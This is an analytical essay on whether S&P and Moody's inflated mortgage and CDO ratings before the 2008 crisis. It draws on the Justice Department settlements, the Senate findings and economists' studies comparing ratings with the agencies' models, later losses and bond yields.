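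The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission wrote in its final report, published in January 2011, that investment banks had paid the agencies large fees to obtain the ratings they wanted. The commission counted nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities that Moody's had rated AAA from 2000 to 2007.

The Senate subcommittee concluded in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* that inaccurate AAA ratings were "a key cause of the financial crisis", and blamed the inaccuracy partly on the way banks paid for ratings. It also blamed the drive for market share, pressure from banks, inaccurate models, too few resources for rating and monitoring, and rules that reserved some purchases for highly rated securities. Inaccurate models and too few resources could produce bad ratings even without pressure from clients.

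According to the subcommittee's report, Frank Raiter, who had run S&P's RMBS ratings group, said that senior managers would not pay to update the RMBS model with new loan data because S&P already rated a very large share of the market, often 92 percent or more, and a better model "would not add to S&P's revenues". In this account, S&P neglected accuracy because its customers didn't pay extra for it, not because a bank pressed for a higher grade. A dominant agency can do that more safely than one with close rivals.

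### A model update that would have cost S&P business

*Annex 1* to the Justice Department's 2015 settlement with S&P is a statement of facts that S&P acknowledged. It includes the history of an update to CDO Evaluator, one of the models S&P used to rate CDOs.

In 2004 the head of S&P's global CDO group set two goals for the new version. It should have little effect on deals built from speculative-grade debt, where S&P had business to lose. For investment-grade deals, it should raise ratings by two or three notches so that S&P could win more business rating synthetic CDOs, which sell insurance against bond defaults instead of owning the bonds. He resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes because he expected them to hurt S&P's market share, and he said another managing director did the same. In May 2004 he told colleagues to begin testing his own table of default assumptions with customers,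 a decision he later described as "in part based upon business decisions, considerations". S&P never adopted the table.

Work on the update continued without it. S&P planned to release the updated model, E3, sometime after July 11, 2005, and sent several investment banks information about it. One bank replied that the existing model gave the best ratings of any of the three agencies on certain pools of lower-rated assets. The bank said S&P would lose that advantage with E3 and would not make up for it on better assets, because Moody's and Fitch "can do better than E3 already".

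An S&P "client value manager" passed on these comments in emails on July 18 and 19. On July 20, the managing director who by then ran the CDO group told the head of structured finance that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the release. She cited the bank's warning about missed business.

Few documents from this period connect a client's complaint to a decision so directly. S&P had promised in its published code that business relationships would not affect its ratings, but one affected the timing of E3, a model for producing those ratings. The statement of facts does not give the rating that any particular deal would have received under E3. It also does not establish that E3 was more accurate than the version it was meant to replace, so the client may have been right to object to it, even if its motives were selfish.

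### Moody's easier standard for its top grade

Moody's was worried about synthetic CDOs in the same months of 2004. According to the Justice Department's *Annex 1* to the Moody's settlement, a March 18 memo warned executives that Moody's "may not be able to compete" under its current standard for Aaa (its equivalent of AAA). That month, an analyst who had consulted banks that issued CDOs told senior managers that Moody's would not get to rate any of those banks' synthetic deals unless its subordination requirements were compatible with S&P's.

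On April 15 the committee that oversaw Moody's structured finance ratings voted to have a task force study the standard and, in the meantime, authorised an easier one for synthetic CDOs with fixed pools. According to the committee's minutes, the old target's extreme conservatism was "a serious business issue for synthetics", and Moody's would make no formal announcement.

In Moody's published table of expected losses, the ten-year limit was 0.0055 percent for Aaa and 0.055 percent for Aa1, the next grade down. The committee allowed analysts to use the geometric mean of the two limits:

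√(0.0055 × 0.055) ≈ 0.0174 percent

On a $100 million tranche, the maximum expected loss for an Aaa rating rose from $5,500 to about $17,400. In 2006 the committee also permitted the ordinary average of the two limits, about 0.030 percent, or five and a half times the published Aaa limit.

Moody's built the geometric mean into its public rating model, CDOROM, but outside users would not easily have noticed it. By 2005 Moody's had extended the easier standard to CDOs that owned their bonds. Many arrangers knew about this, but Moody's published nothing to inform investors in general. It stopped using the easier standard in November 2008, after the mass downgrades, and did not announce that change either.

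The committee did have an analytical argument for the change, noting that the Aaa target was far stricter than the historical default rate of Aaa corporate bonds and that no other grade's target differed so much from its historical rate. The minutes describe the change as "certainly ad hoc" but apparently justified. An agency with no competitors might have made the same change on the same grounds, though it would have had less reason to keep quiet about it.

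The change was also small. When Moody's removed the geometric mean from CDOROM in 2010, it described the new results as about half a notch more conservative at the Aaa level, which is too little to explain why Aaa tranches fell to junk. The episode matters more as evidence of catering. In the spring of 2004, both agencies were looking for ways to grant higher ratings on the same product, each with its market share in mind. If issuers had merely shopped among agencies with fixed standards, Moody's would have kept its target and lost the synthetic deals.

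Moody's also revised its assumptions about correlation and tested the new ones on four CDOs. Expected losses fell for the two that held RMBS, hardly changed for one with mixed assets, and rose for one that held other CDOs. In February 2005 managers said that the change had "made us more competitive", although Moody's was still stricter than S&P. By then issuers were filling their CDOs with RMBS, which raised the risk of joint defaults. Four test cases are too few to show that Moody's chose the assumptions for commercial reasons.

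### Warnings at S&P before the downgrades

S&P's surveillance group rechecked the ratings of securities already on the market. According to the Justice Department, the group's head sent colleagues a spreadsheet named "Subprime_Trouble" in November 2006. It showed that in more than half of the subprime deals S&P had rated that year, seriously overdue loans already amounted to at least a quarter of the cushion protecting the lowest rated class from losses. By January 2007 the group was discussing a deflating housing bubble, and its minutes record that bonds rated A and below were in trouble in 80 percent of deals.

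On February 7 the surveillance staff recommended putting the lower tranches of about 30 deals on public watch for a downgrade, and those of about 20 more on an internal list. According to their agenda, staff would discuss and understand the "impact of rating actions to the SF [structured finance] business" before taking rating actions. Five days later, a committee that included members of the group that rated new RMBS chose only 18 tranches from 11 deals for the public watch.

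Witnesses disagree about the reason for the decision to allow only "incremental downgrades". Immediately afterward, the head of surveillance wrote to a managing director that she was "fine with where we are", but several of her colleagues said she regularly complained that executives were preventing downgrades for fear of losing business. The managing director said a colleague told him at the time that the head of structured finance, who was not part of the analytical staff, had made the decision.

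By June, analysts had rechecked all 18,000 subprime RMBS ratings that S&P had issued since 1996. For tranches rated BBB or lower, seriously overdue loans on average exceeded the entire remaining cushion. S&P put 612 classes on watch on July 10 and began its mass downgrades two days later. Until July 10, it had kept rating new CDOs backed by subprime RMBS without adjusting its criteria for the downgrades its analysts expected.

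S&P's delay in downgrading mortgage bonds mattered mainly because the ratings of CDOs depended on the grades of the bonds inside them. Until S&P downgraded the bonds, arrangers could use the old grades to obtain high ratings for new CDOs and sell them to new buyers. The delay changed little for the mortgage bonds themselves, since the borrowers would default whatever grade the bonds carried.

### What the settlements admitted

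| | S&P | Moody's |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2015 | January 2017 |
| Total payment | $1.375 billion | $863.8 million |
| Federal civil penalty | $687.5 million | $437.5 million |
| Payment to states and the District of Columbia | $687.5 million | $426.3 million |
| Federal lawsuit | Filed in February 2013 | None filed; the settlement covered potential claims |

S&P and Moody's each acknowledged a statement of facts, and both settled without a trial. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with S&P states that no court had ruled on the merits. It leaves open criminal liability, the liability of individuals and claims by private investors. PBS reported that S&P did not have to admit wrongdoing. Moody's (2017) said that its settlement contained no finding that it had broken the law and no admission of liability, and that it stood behind the integrity of its ratings.

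In the Justice Department's announcement of the S&P settlement, one official said that the company had admitted facts "that make clear its own unlawful role" in the crisis. S&P acknowledged the facts but did not concede that it had broken the law. Some of the most damaging facts are also accounts of what employees said, such as colleagues' reports of complaints by the head of surveillance.

Moody's acknowledged that some Aaa tranches would have needed more protection under its published targets, but the statement of facts does not give the number. Moody's also promised to keep commercial staff out of rating decisions and the development of methods for at least five years. S&P had announced a similar precaution much earlier, in February 2006, when it said it had formally separated its commercial and analytical work starting in 2004, before the bank's complaint led it to slow the release of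 E3.

S&P reached a separate settlement with the SEC in January 2015 over ratings of commercial mortgage securities in 2011, after the crisis.

### The agencies' defence

The agencies' legal defence began with their usual disclaimer that ratings are opinions, so a failed AAA security did not by itself prove fraud. In their lawsuits against S&P, the Justice Department and the states therefore also alleged that it had falsely told investors that its ratings were objective and not influenced by its business with the banks. Calling ratings opinions does not rebut the charge that an agency let revenue affect them after promising it would not.

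S&P had also argued that the government sued in retaliation for its 2011 downgrade of the United States. S&P withdrew that claim when it settled and acknowledged that the evidence the government had handed over did not support it.

The agencies' factual defense was that the errors in their models were honest mistakes. Some of the government's evidence fits this. According to the Justice Department, Moody's began using a shortcut for RMBS in 2001 that did not calculate expected losses on tranches below Aaa, although its published method required that calculation. Moody's had designed the shortcut to reproduce the results of its earlier model. In October 2007 a senior manager wrote that, on a first check, the resulting ratings were "4 notches off". That error is much larger than the half notch on CDOs, but the statement of facts does not connect it to a client's demand.

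Moody's also wrongly compared discounted losses with undiscounted targets, which made good ratings easier to get when interest rates were high. One analyst called this "wrong" in December 2004, and another estimated that correcting it would change a ten-year rating by one notch at most. The original mistake may well have been innocent, but Moody's knowingly kept it in 2005, when it considered a corrected table and rejected it.

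The agencies also pointed out that almost everyone had failed to foresee the fall in house prices. Banks and institutional investors had put their own money into mortgage securities and lost heavily, and Lynch recounts that three of the largest independent investment banks collapsed. These investors had strong reason to look for trouble, so their failure to see it supports the agencies' argument. This support is weaker where they had relied on the agencies' ratings, because they were then repeating the agencies' mistake. The argument is also stronger for ratings from 2005 than for those from the spring of 2007, when S&P's own staff were already discussing a deflating bubble.

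*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* quotes a Moody's managing director who wrote that the rating errors made the company look either incompetent or as if it had sold its "soul".

### How far documents can settle the question

Investigators choose which documents to publish. The Senate subcommittee reviewed hundreds of thousands of them, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Its staff compiled a chart of excerpts, titled "Competitive Pressures Affecting Ratings", as an exhibit for its April 2010 hearing. Nobody compiled a matching chart of times when analysts refused a client and their managers supported them. The contents of the two statements of facts were selected differently, because both the government and the company had to accept each statement.

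The agencies produced so much correspondence that it matters how investigators selected the emails they quoted. To take invented numbers, 1,000 employees who each sent 20 emails every working day for four years would send about 20 million. If only one in a million revealed an improper motive, investigators would still have 20 to quote, enough for a damning report about a mostly honest company. Managers at an honest agency would also complain to one another about lost deals, so such an email proves little unless a change in the ratings followed.

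Decisions about criteria are better evidence than stray remarks, because a model applies the same rule to every deal it rates. When Moody's put an easier target into CDOROM, the change could affect every synthetic Aaa tranche that the model assessed, and the approximate size of the change is known. No comparable figure exists for the delay of E3 or for the pressure that S&P's surveillance staff described. Economists had to compare large numbers of published ratings with the agencies' own model results to find out how much such pressure moved ratings overall.

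## Ratings compared with the agencies' own models and with later losses

Economists have compared pre-crisis ratings with the results of the agencies' own models and with later downgrades, defaults and losses. A rating well above the model's result means that the agency departed from its main method, perhaps for a good reason. Bad outcomes alone are weaker evidence of a conflict of interest, since honest mistakes also produce them.

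### How much AAA the model allowed

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses one agency's model results for 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007. The paper does not name the agency, but *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) identifies it as S&P.

S&P's model simulated defaults among the assets in a CDO's pool and produced a "scenario default rate" for each grade. For AAA, this was a loss that the pool had only a tiny chance of exceeding. If the rate was 30 percent, lower tranches had to make up 30 percent of the deal, so at most 70 percent could be AAA. Griffin and Tang subtracted this maximum from the share that S&P actually rated AAA and called the difference the adjustment.

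On average, the model allowed 63.4 percent of a CDO to be AAA, while S&P rated 75.5 percent AAA. The average adjustment was 12.1 percentage points, or $121 million of bonds in a $1 billion CDO. The adjustment was smallest in 2003 and 2004 and reached 18.2 percentage points in 2007.

S&P added most to the AAA share of CDOs where its model allowed the least. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the model allowed a 42.6 percent AAA share and S&P added another 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth with the highest results, S&P added almost nothing. CDOs with very different pools therefore ended up with AAA tranches of similar size.

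The agencies had told investors that a rating also depended on factors outside the model, such as the manager's record, insurance and access to emergency cash. Griffin and Tang tested the factors they could measure. Manager experience, insurance and emergency cash together explained less than an additional 1 percent of the variation in adjustments. Deals whose assets exceeded their debts by more should have earned larger adjustments, but they got smaller ones.

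Griffin and Tang also checked whether S&P's separate cash-flow test could justify the adjustments, since a CDO whose assets pay a lot of interest can survive more defaults than the default model alone predicts. Among the 408 CDOs for which they had cash-flow results, S&P did not make larger adjustments where those results were better. Griffin and Tang concede that an unobserved factor might still explain the pattern.

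CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. Griffin and Tang's estimates imply that a CDO with a 10-point larger adjustment had 21 to 38 percent higher odds of a more severe downgrade, depending on their controls. But if S&P went back to its model, it would downgrade the CDOs with the largest adjustments whether or not they lost more money. The result is therefore better evidence that S&P departed from its model than that the departures cost investors money.

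### An AA standard for AAA bonds

The model also needed a target for each grade, the highest chance of default that S&P would accept. Griffin and Tang compared the targets S&P published with the ones it used. The 2012 published version of their study reports that before April 2007, 91.2 percent of AAA-rated CDOs met only S&P's target for AA.

According to the 2009 draft, the looser target made the average AAA tranche about 2.7 points larger. Around April 1, 2007, S&P began applying the published target to new CDOs but kept the old one for rechecking earlier deals. Griffin and Tang searched for an announcement of the change and found none. For grades of BBB and below, S&P had used stricter targets than it published, which is hard to explain as a favour to issuers, but those tranches were only about 5 percent of the rated total.

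Griffin and Tang then combined the adjustments with the looser target. On average, the AAA tranches had only as much protection as S&P's model and published targets required for BBB. In the draft, they estimate the difference in value at about $94 million per CDO, or $86 billion for the whole sample. This doesn't mean that S&P's analysts privately thought the tranches were BBB, since they may have believed the model was too harsh. The calculation doesn't account for any sound reason they had to go beyond the model.

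### Two groups using the same model

Griffin and Tang, in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two groups within S&P. The ratings group dealt with the banks and assigned the original ratings. The surveillance group checked deals afterwards, and its warnings about mortgage bonds appear in the Justice Department's documents. Both groups used the same model, but each had some discretion over the inputs.

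The sample was 355 CDOs that the surveillance group had reviewed within 180 days of the original rating. Surveillance used a higher correlation than the ratings group for 58.6 percent of them and a lower one for 38.9 percent. It judged the pool's average quality to be at least one notch worse in 36.8 percent of cases and at least one notch better in 9.9 percent. S&P later made deeper downgrades where surveillance had raised the correlation most, so the surveillance group's figures seem to have been more accurate.

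Timing could explain part of the difference, because many CDOs had not bought all their assets when S&P first rated them. But the gap also appeared among CDOs that had bought all or nearly all of their assets, and in the years before 2007.

The gap was small, though, as the surveillance group's inputs raised the AAA scenario default rate by an average of 1.6 percentage points, from 32.5 percent. Griffin and Tang had measured the 12.1-point adjustment from surveillance reports, so the ratings group's softer inputs could account for only a small part of it.

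By the surveillance group's new figures, 19.7 percent of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed S&P's own test for the grade. It is more troubling that S&P had not downgraded those tranches by the time of the first surveillance report.

### How each agency responded to a more lenient rival

None of this establishes why S&P went beyond its model. Griffin and colleagues examined whether competition was the reason, using 716 CDOs that both S&P and Moody's had rated. They collected each agency's inputs and rebuilt both models. Their copy of S&P's model closely reproduced that model's known results, but they could not check their copy of Moody's model because Moody's did not disclose its results.

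The agencies' default probabilities for the same pools differed by 30 percent on average, and their correlations by 57 percent. When run through a single model, these differences changed the share that could be rated AAA by an average of 6 percentage points. Yet in a larger sample of CDOs that both agencies rated, their grades matched for 96 percent of the money in AAA tranches.

When the two agencies' models disagreed, the stricter agency tended to adjust its result toward the more lenient one. When S&P's model allowed 10 points less AAA than Moody's, S&P's adjustment was about 7 points larger. When Moody's model allowed 10 points less than S&P's, Moody's adjustment was about 3.5 points larger. If both agencies had kept to their standards, the arranger would have had to satisfy the stricter one or do without its AAA rating. The agencies did not discuss deals with each other, but a banker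 could tell one what the other had offered.

The estimate has a weakness because S&P's model result is used to calculate both the adjustment and the gap between the agencies. If custom fixed AAA tranches at about 75 percent of every CDO, a low result from S&P's model would produce both a large adjustment and a large gap, even if Moody's view had no influence on S&P. Griffin and colleagues reduce this problem by controlling for S&P's own estimate of the pool's risk, among other things, which lowers S&P's estimated response from 11 points to 7.

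Catering should also be lopsided, since an agency under competitive pressure has a reason to match a more lenient rival but no reason to match a stricter one. The evidence is mixed. S&P responded more strongly when Moody's was more lenient, but the difference is not clear-cut once all the controls are included. When Griffin and colleagues used only the disagreements over inputs, Moody's response was lopsided and S&P's was not.

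They suggest that bankers usually designed deals to fit Moody's model, so S&P ended up near Moody's result whichever agency was stricter. Their evidence is that AAA tranches were on average 6.5 points away from the size Moody's model implied and 8.4 points away from the size S&P's model implied. S&P might also have had outside information that happened to agree with Moody's.

The later downgrades count against that last possibility. An agency with good outside information should have kept its view, but where S&P had originally thought a pool riskier than Moody's did, it later downgraded the CDO further than Moody's did. Griffin and colleagues conclude that catering is the better explanation, though they don't claim to rule out others. The documents strengthen the case, because they show managers at each agency worrying about losing CDO business because of the other's standards.

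### One rating or several

If issuers shopped among honest agencies, securities with a single rating should have performed worse than those with several. Two studies tested this prediction and reached opposite results.

In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) compared the original and January 2008 ratings of 30,499 tranches, mostly mortgage securities, that 534 CDOs held as assets. In this simple comparison, the share downgraded rose with the number of ratings, from 12.8 percent of tranches with one rating to 16.2 percent of those with two and 21.8 percent of those with three.

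However, most of the tranches with a single rating dated from 2004 and 2005, and relatively few were home equity securities, the category that included subprime loans. When Benmelech and Dlugosz compared tranches of the same year and type, a single rating raised the chance of a downgrade by 6.1 percentage points. Among tranches that started at AAA, it raised the chance by 13.8 points in one version of the test, but the effect was smaller and not statistically significant in another.

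S&P rated about 70 percent of the tranches that had only one rating, and tranches rated only by S&P were the most likely to be downgraded. One would expect this if issuers took their weaker deals to the most lenient agency. Benmelech and Dlugosz give an example from December 2005, when S&P updated its CDO criteria and put tranches from 18 deals on watch. Fourteen of those deals were rated only by S&P. For CDOs of corporate debt, S&P had been assuming no correlation between companies in different industries, and an analyst at the bank Nomura thought the issuers had probably shopped for that leniency.

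Griffin and colleagues studied 2,790 CDOs and found the reverse. They used "events of default", which are breaches of a CDO's terms, from failing a test of its assets to missing an interest payment. CDOs rated by only one of the two big agencies had 0.28 times the odds of such an event as CDOs rated by both, or 0.37 times after allowing for the yield at issue. This result came from the 2006 and 2007 CDOs. Among earlier CDOs, those with both ratings did about as well as the others or slightly better.

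| | Benmelech and Dlugosz | Griffin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Securities | Tranches held by CDOs, mostly mortgage securities | CDOs themselves |
| Original grades | All grades | AAA |
| Outcome | Downgrades by January 2008 | Downgrades by June 2010; events of default |
| Share with one rating | 6% of tranches | 11% of CDOs, counting only Moody's and S&P |
| Which did worse | One rating, for the same year and type | Both ratings, in 2006 and 2007 |

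These results can both be right, because Benmelech and Dlugosz studied individual tranches, while Griffin and colleagues studied whole CDOs. Benmelech and Dlugosz's data also stop in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. The mix of CDO types doesn't explain the disagreement. Benmelech and Dlugosz drew their tranches from CDOs that held asset-backed securities, and when Griffin and colleagues repeated their own test on only CDOs of this type, they again found that those with both ratings did worse.

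The tranches inside CDOs were also an unusual selection. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer (2012), in *Lemons and CDOs*, matched the assets of 528 CDOs with a database of more than 84,000 asset-backed securities. Securities inside CDOs suffered downgrades at least twice as severe as other securities with the same original rating. Those that appeared both in CDOs that owned their assets and in synthetic CDOs did worst, yet they averaged 2.5 ratings, compared with 2.1 for securities outside CDOs. CDO managers chose the assets in Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, so the number of ratings on a tranche may partly reflect the managers' choices.

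Benmelech and Dlugosz's result is evidence of shopping, but only for a small part of the market. Of the 4,938 downgraded tranches in their sample, 238 had a single rating. Even if shopping caused all 238 of those downgrades, it would explain only about 5 percent of the downgraded tranches. They say it is not clear that shopping led to the collapse.

The CDO result is hard to reconcile with shopping among honest agencies, because a second honest AAA should never be a bad sign. It doesn't prove catering either. Griffin and colleagues found that S&P's adjustments were no larger on CDOs that Moody's also rated than on CDOs that S&P rated without Moody's, so the adjustments can't explain why CDOs with both ratings did worse. Griffin and colleagues suggest that issuers may have sought a second rating for marginal deals, or sold those deals to less sophisticated buyers.

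The way adjustments followed a rival's model is therefore better evidence of catering than the number of ratings. Evidence of catering does not rule out shopping, because an agency has a reason to cater only if its client can take the deal to another agency.

### Mortgage securities during the boom

The CDO studies took the ratings of the underlying mortgage bonds as given. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, tested those ratings for 3,144 deals from 2001 to 2007, nearly 90 percent of the market in subprime and Alt-A securities. (Alt-A loans fall between prime and subprime, and lenders often made them with little proof of income.) The researchers predicted defaults with a simple model that used only information available when the agencies first rated each deal, and checked whether the subordination kept pace with the predicted risk.

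The average cushion in subprime deals kept pace with the risk of the loans until the end of 2004. From then until mid-2007, it stayed about the same while the loans became riskier. As an invented example, if the cushion is 12 percent and expected losses rise from 4 to 8 percent, the cushion falls from three times expected losses to one and a half times, although the rating is still AAA.

A Moody's executive told the Senate that the firm had raised its loss forecasts and required protection for subprime deals by about 30 percent between 2003 and 2006. This is compatible with the finding, because protection can increase and still lag behind the risk.

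The agencies could tell riskier pools from safer ones, since loans in deals with larger cushions against losses generally defaulted more. But in every year from 2001 to 2007, deals with many low-documentation loans did worse than their ratings implied, even compared with other risky deals. This pattern was visible in data that were public before the crisis began.

Rating standards fell while deal volume was at its peak, as Bolton and colleagues and Mathis and colleagues would predict. The trouble with low-documentation loans fits Skreta and Veldkamp's argument about assets that are hard to assess. However, Ashcraft and colleagues reasonably call their evidence on incentives inconclusive. Agencies that sincerely expected house prices to keep rising would also have required too little protection in those years. And an error already present in 2001, before the boom, looks more like something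 the agencies had long overlooked than a response to the pressure of 2006.

He, Qian and Strahan (2011), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, examined commercial pressure more directly by asking whether agencies favoured the large issuers that brought them the most business. In 2004 to 2006, mortgage securities from large issuers had higher initial yields than similar securities from small issuers, and their prices later fell further. Neither difference should have appeared if a grade meant the same for every issuer.

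This evidence is still indirect, because large issuers might have packaged riskier loans for reasons unrelated to rating fees. A more direct test would compare two agencies' ratings of the same deal when the arranger was a major client of one and a minor client of the other.

### Downgrades, defaults and losses

Downgrades overstate what holders of ordinary AAA mortgage securities lost. By 2013, losses averaged 2.3 percent on AAA-rated RMBS without backing from a government agency or government-sponsored company. The subprime ones did particularly well, and a small share of all securities accounted for most of the losses. Small losses can lead to severe downgrades because a senior tranche that loses 2 percent of its value has defaulted. An agency such as S&P, which rates the chance of default, should give the tranche a very low grade once that loss is likely.

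Still, 2.3 percent is about 400 times Moody's published ten-year limit on expected losses for Aaa securities. But that limit is an average over good and bad decades, and this one was extremely bad for housing, so a single collapse can't establish what the average loss on such securities would be. It is fair to conclude that the original ratings were too high, but by less than a later junk rating suggests.

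Faltin-Traeger and Mayer cite an estimate by Cordell and colleagues that 727 CDOs built from mortgage securities, worth $641 billion at issue, would eventually lose $420 billion. Losses of about two thirds of the total had to reach far into the AAA tranches.

Financial firms' write-downs show the same contrast. By February 2009, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz, banks, insurers and other firms around the world had written down $218 billion on CDOs of asset-backed securities and $85 billion on RMBS. A write-down lowers an asset's recorded value, and some of that value may come back, so these figures are not final losses either.

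### How much wrong models can explain

In his firm's defence, S&P's president said that it had allowed for some fall in house prices but not for such a steep one. Griffin and Tang's figures for different kinds of CDO give the claim of honest error considerable support:

| What the CDO held | Share rated AAA | Adjustment beyond the model | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgage-related | 79.8% | 8.1 points | 78.6% |
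| Other CDOs | 71.5% | 14.7 points | 63.0% |
| Corporate loans | 72.6% | 16.0 points | 30.0% |
| Corporate bonds | 72.8% | 10.4 points | 24.0% |

CDOs of mortgage-related securities performed worst, although they had received the smallest adjustments from S&P. If the adjustments had been the main cause of the failures, CDOs of corporate loans should have done worst. The adjustments helped predict which CDOs of a given type would fail, but the assets in the pool mattered more.

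Benmelech and Dlugosz found that mortgage securities made up about 70 percent of these CDOs' assets, and other CDOs with housing exposure another 19 percent. About three quarters of the assets came from 2005 and 2006. The pools had little real diversification, so their senior ratings depended heavily on the assumed correlation, as in the example of the two bonds.

A rough calculation shows that the adjustments added little to AAA holders' losses on these CDOs. Suppose the average CDO lost 65.5 percent of its value, in line with Cordell and colleagues' estimate. With 79.8 percent rated AAA, the lower tranches absorb the first 20.2 points of loss and the AAA holders bear the other 45.3, which is 57 percent of their money. If S&P had kept to its model, only 71.7 percent would have been rated AAA, and those holders would have lost 52 percent. Applying the published default target as well would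 have reduced the loss to about 50 percent. To avoid losses altogether, the AAA share would have had to be below 35 percent, far less than S&P's model allowed.

So most of the failure of these CDOs came from the model or its inputs, though not all of that was necessarily honest error. Any inflation in the ratings of mortgage bonds carried over into the CDOs that held them. The agencies also chose their own correlation figures, and managers at Moody's had noted that theirs helped the company compete. Arturo Cifuentes, who testified to the Senate in 2008, thought that Moody's newer method for these CDOs used more relaxed assumptions than the one it replaced, though he called his rough check inconclusive.

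The agencies also had warnings. In January 2003 two risk specialists, Donald van Deventer and Kenji Imai, wrote that the usual models left out the possibility that a single economic shock could hit many borrowers at once. The problem had recently appeared in CDOs of high-yield corporate bonds, which accounted for nearly 30 percent of structured finance downgrades in 2002 and 2003.

An agency can ignore such warnings out of overconfidence rather than concern for its fees. The three agencies' ratings were also very similar, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 in Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample. Shared methods would produce that agreement, but so would competition in which each agency matched the most lenient of the others.

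## Bond prices: whether investors allowed for biased ratings

A buyer who suspected a rating was too high could still buy the bond but ask for a higher return. Economists have looked for signs of this in yields, the annual return a buyer earns if the issuer pays in full. They usually measure a yield as its spread over US Treasury bonds of similar length, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

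The test compares bonds with the same grade that were issued at about the same time. If buyers relied only on ratings, as the trusting investors in some of the models do, differences in yield within a grade should be unrelated to which bonds later failed. If buyers saw risks that the ratings missed, the bonds with higher yields should have done worse.

That second result would still be ambiguous, because each grade covers a range of risks and a careful buyer can tell a strong BBB bond from a weak one without suspecting anyone of inflating ratings. Extra yield is stronger evidence that investors allowed for bias when it appears alongside a motive for the agency to be lenient, such as a very large client, or a possible sign of shopping, such as a missing second rating.

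### Large issuers and single ratings

He and colleagues found higher initial yields on mortgage securities from large issuers. Griffin and colleagues take this to mean that investors were at least partly aware of the additional risk. It is hard to tell from the later fall in prices whether the extra yield was enough, because a risky bond will fall further in a crash than a safer one even if its buyers paid a fair price.

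*Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2016) found that, below AAA, mortgage tranches with one rating lost more than tranches with several. A seminar summary of an earlier version (Tinbergen Institute, 2013) describes the losses as "much higher". Higher initial yields predicted larger losses among tranches with one rating, but not among those with several. Ratings explained less of the losses among tranches with one rating than among those with several.

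This is roughly what we would expect if buyers treated a lone rating as a possible sign of shopping and did more of their own analysis. Kronlund found a related pattern in corporate bonds, where issuers' tendency to use agencies that favoured them was strongest among bonds with one rating. Corporate bond issuers also often delayed the less favourable ratings until after the sale.

Among AAA mortgage tranches, 93 percent had two or three AAA ratings, and these ratings agreed 97 percent of the time. According to He and colleagues, the agencies may have been catering to investors who could not buy a tranche without several AAA ratings. But shared methods could also explain the agreement, as with the similar ratings in Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample.

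### Yields within each grade

Adelino (2010), in *Essays on Securitization and the Resolution of Financial Distress*, ran the test separately for each grade. He used 67,412 securities from 5,712 mortgage deals, in data covering about 80 percent of the American market from 2003 to 2007. He compared securities with the same rating from the same quarter, adjusting for their expected life and type.

A typical deal had six or seven AAA tranches with different places in the queue for payment. Those further back had higher yields, which could predict downgrades even if no buyer had studied the loans. Adelino therefore kept only the last AAA tranche in the queue from each pool when he compared the grades.

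The table shows how much more likely a bad outcome was for a security whose yield was at the 75th percentile for its grade rather than the 25th. A downgrade here means a fall of at least one full letter grade.

| Rating at issue | Downgraded by September 2008 | Added chance of a downgrade | Added chance of a fall to CC or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 19.5% | 0.1 points | 0.0 points |
| AA | 48.4% | 2.8 points | 2.2 points |
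| A | 60.7% | 3.9 points | 3.1 points |
| BBB | 68.7% | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |
| BB | 84.9% | 5.8 points | 7.7 points |

Below AAA, all of these effects were statistically significant but modest. An investor who had avoided the high-yielding BBB securities would still have seen the agencies downgrade roughly two thirds of the rest.

Adelino also looked at cases where yields and ratings implied opposite rankings of risk. He matched A-rated securities with unusually high yields to BBB securities with unusually low ones. The agencies later downgraded the A-rated group more often, by 11 percentage points, or by 4 points after he allowed for other differences. When he kept only the cases where yields and ratings conflicted most, the gap was 16 to 26 points. Between AAA and AA securities, ratings were generally a better guide to risk than yields. Adelino acknowledges that the comparison favours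 yields, because he picked the cases where they departed most from the ratings.

These results don't fully match those of He and colleagues, who found that yields were informative only for tranches with one rating. In Adelino's sample, 78 percent of securities had more than one. But if 7 percent of his AAA securities had a single rating, as in He and colleagues' sample, then about 38 percent of his lower-rated securities must have had one, which may be enough to produce his overall result. Adelino also measured downgrades instead of losses.

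AAA securities made up about 90 percent of the value of Adelino's sample, so yields were informative mainly for the remaining 10 percent. Two other studies also suggest that buyers of AAA securities missed important risks. Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016) found that an increase of one standard deviation in a mortgage deal's complexity was associated with 17 percent more defaults on its AAA securities, yet more complex securities did not yield more. Griffin and colleagues report that CDO yields at issue did not reflect the agencies' departures from their models, and that investors paid a premium for two ratings.

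However, the AAA result is less clear when Adelino splits it by year of issue. Among AAA securities from 2006, an extra 10 basis points of yield was associated with a 1.8-percentage-point higher chance of a downgrade by September 2008, compared with 1.2 points for 2007 and 0.4 for 2005. For 2003 and 2004, higher yields were associated with a lower chance of a downgrade, so the near-zero average combines opposite results. Adelino sees no consistent pattern, and the 2006 securities give him some support, since those with higher yields had had fewer downgrades as of March 2008. Still, concluding that AAA yields contained no information would be too strong.

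### What else moves a yield

Yields also reflect risks other than default. One is prepayment. When interest rates fall, homeowners refinance, and investors get their money back just when it can earn less elsewhere. Some tranches are much better protected against this than others. Investors also demand higher yields on securities that are hard to resell.

These other influences were large. In Adelino's sample, the average AAA security paid 122 basis points over Treasuries and the average AA security paid 113, even though AA is the riskier rating. Among securities of the same type, AA paid 15 to 18 basis points more than AAA, as expected. Rating, type, date and expected life together explained only about half of the variation in spreads.

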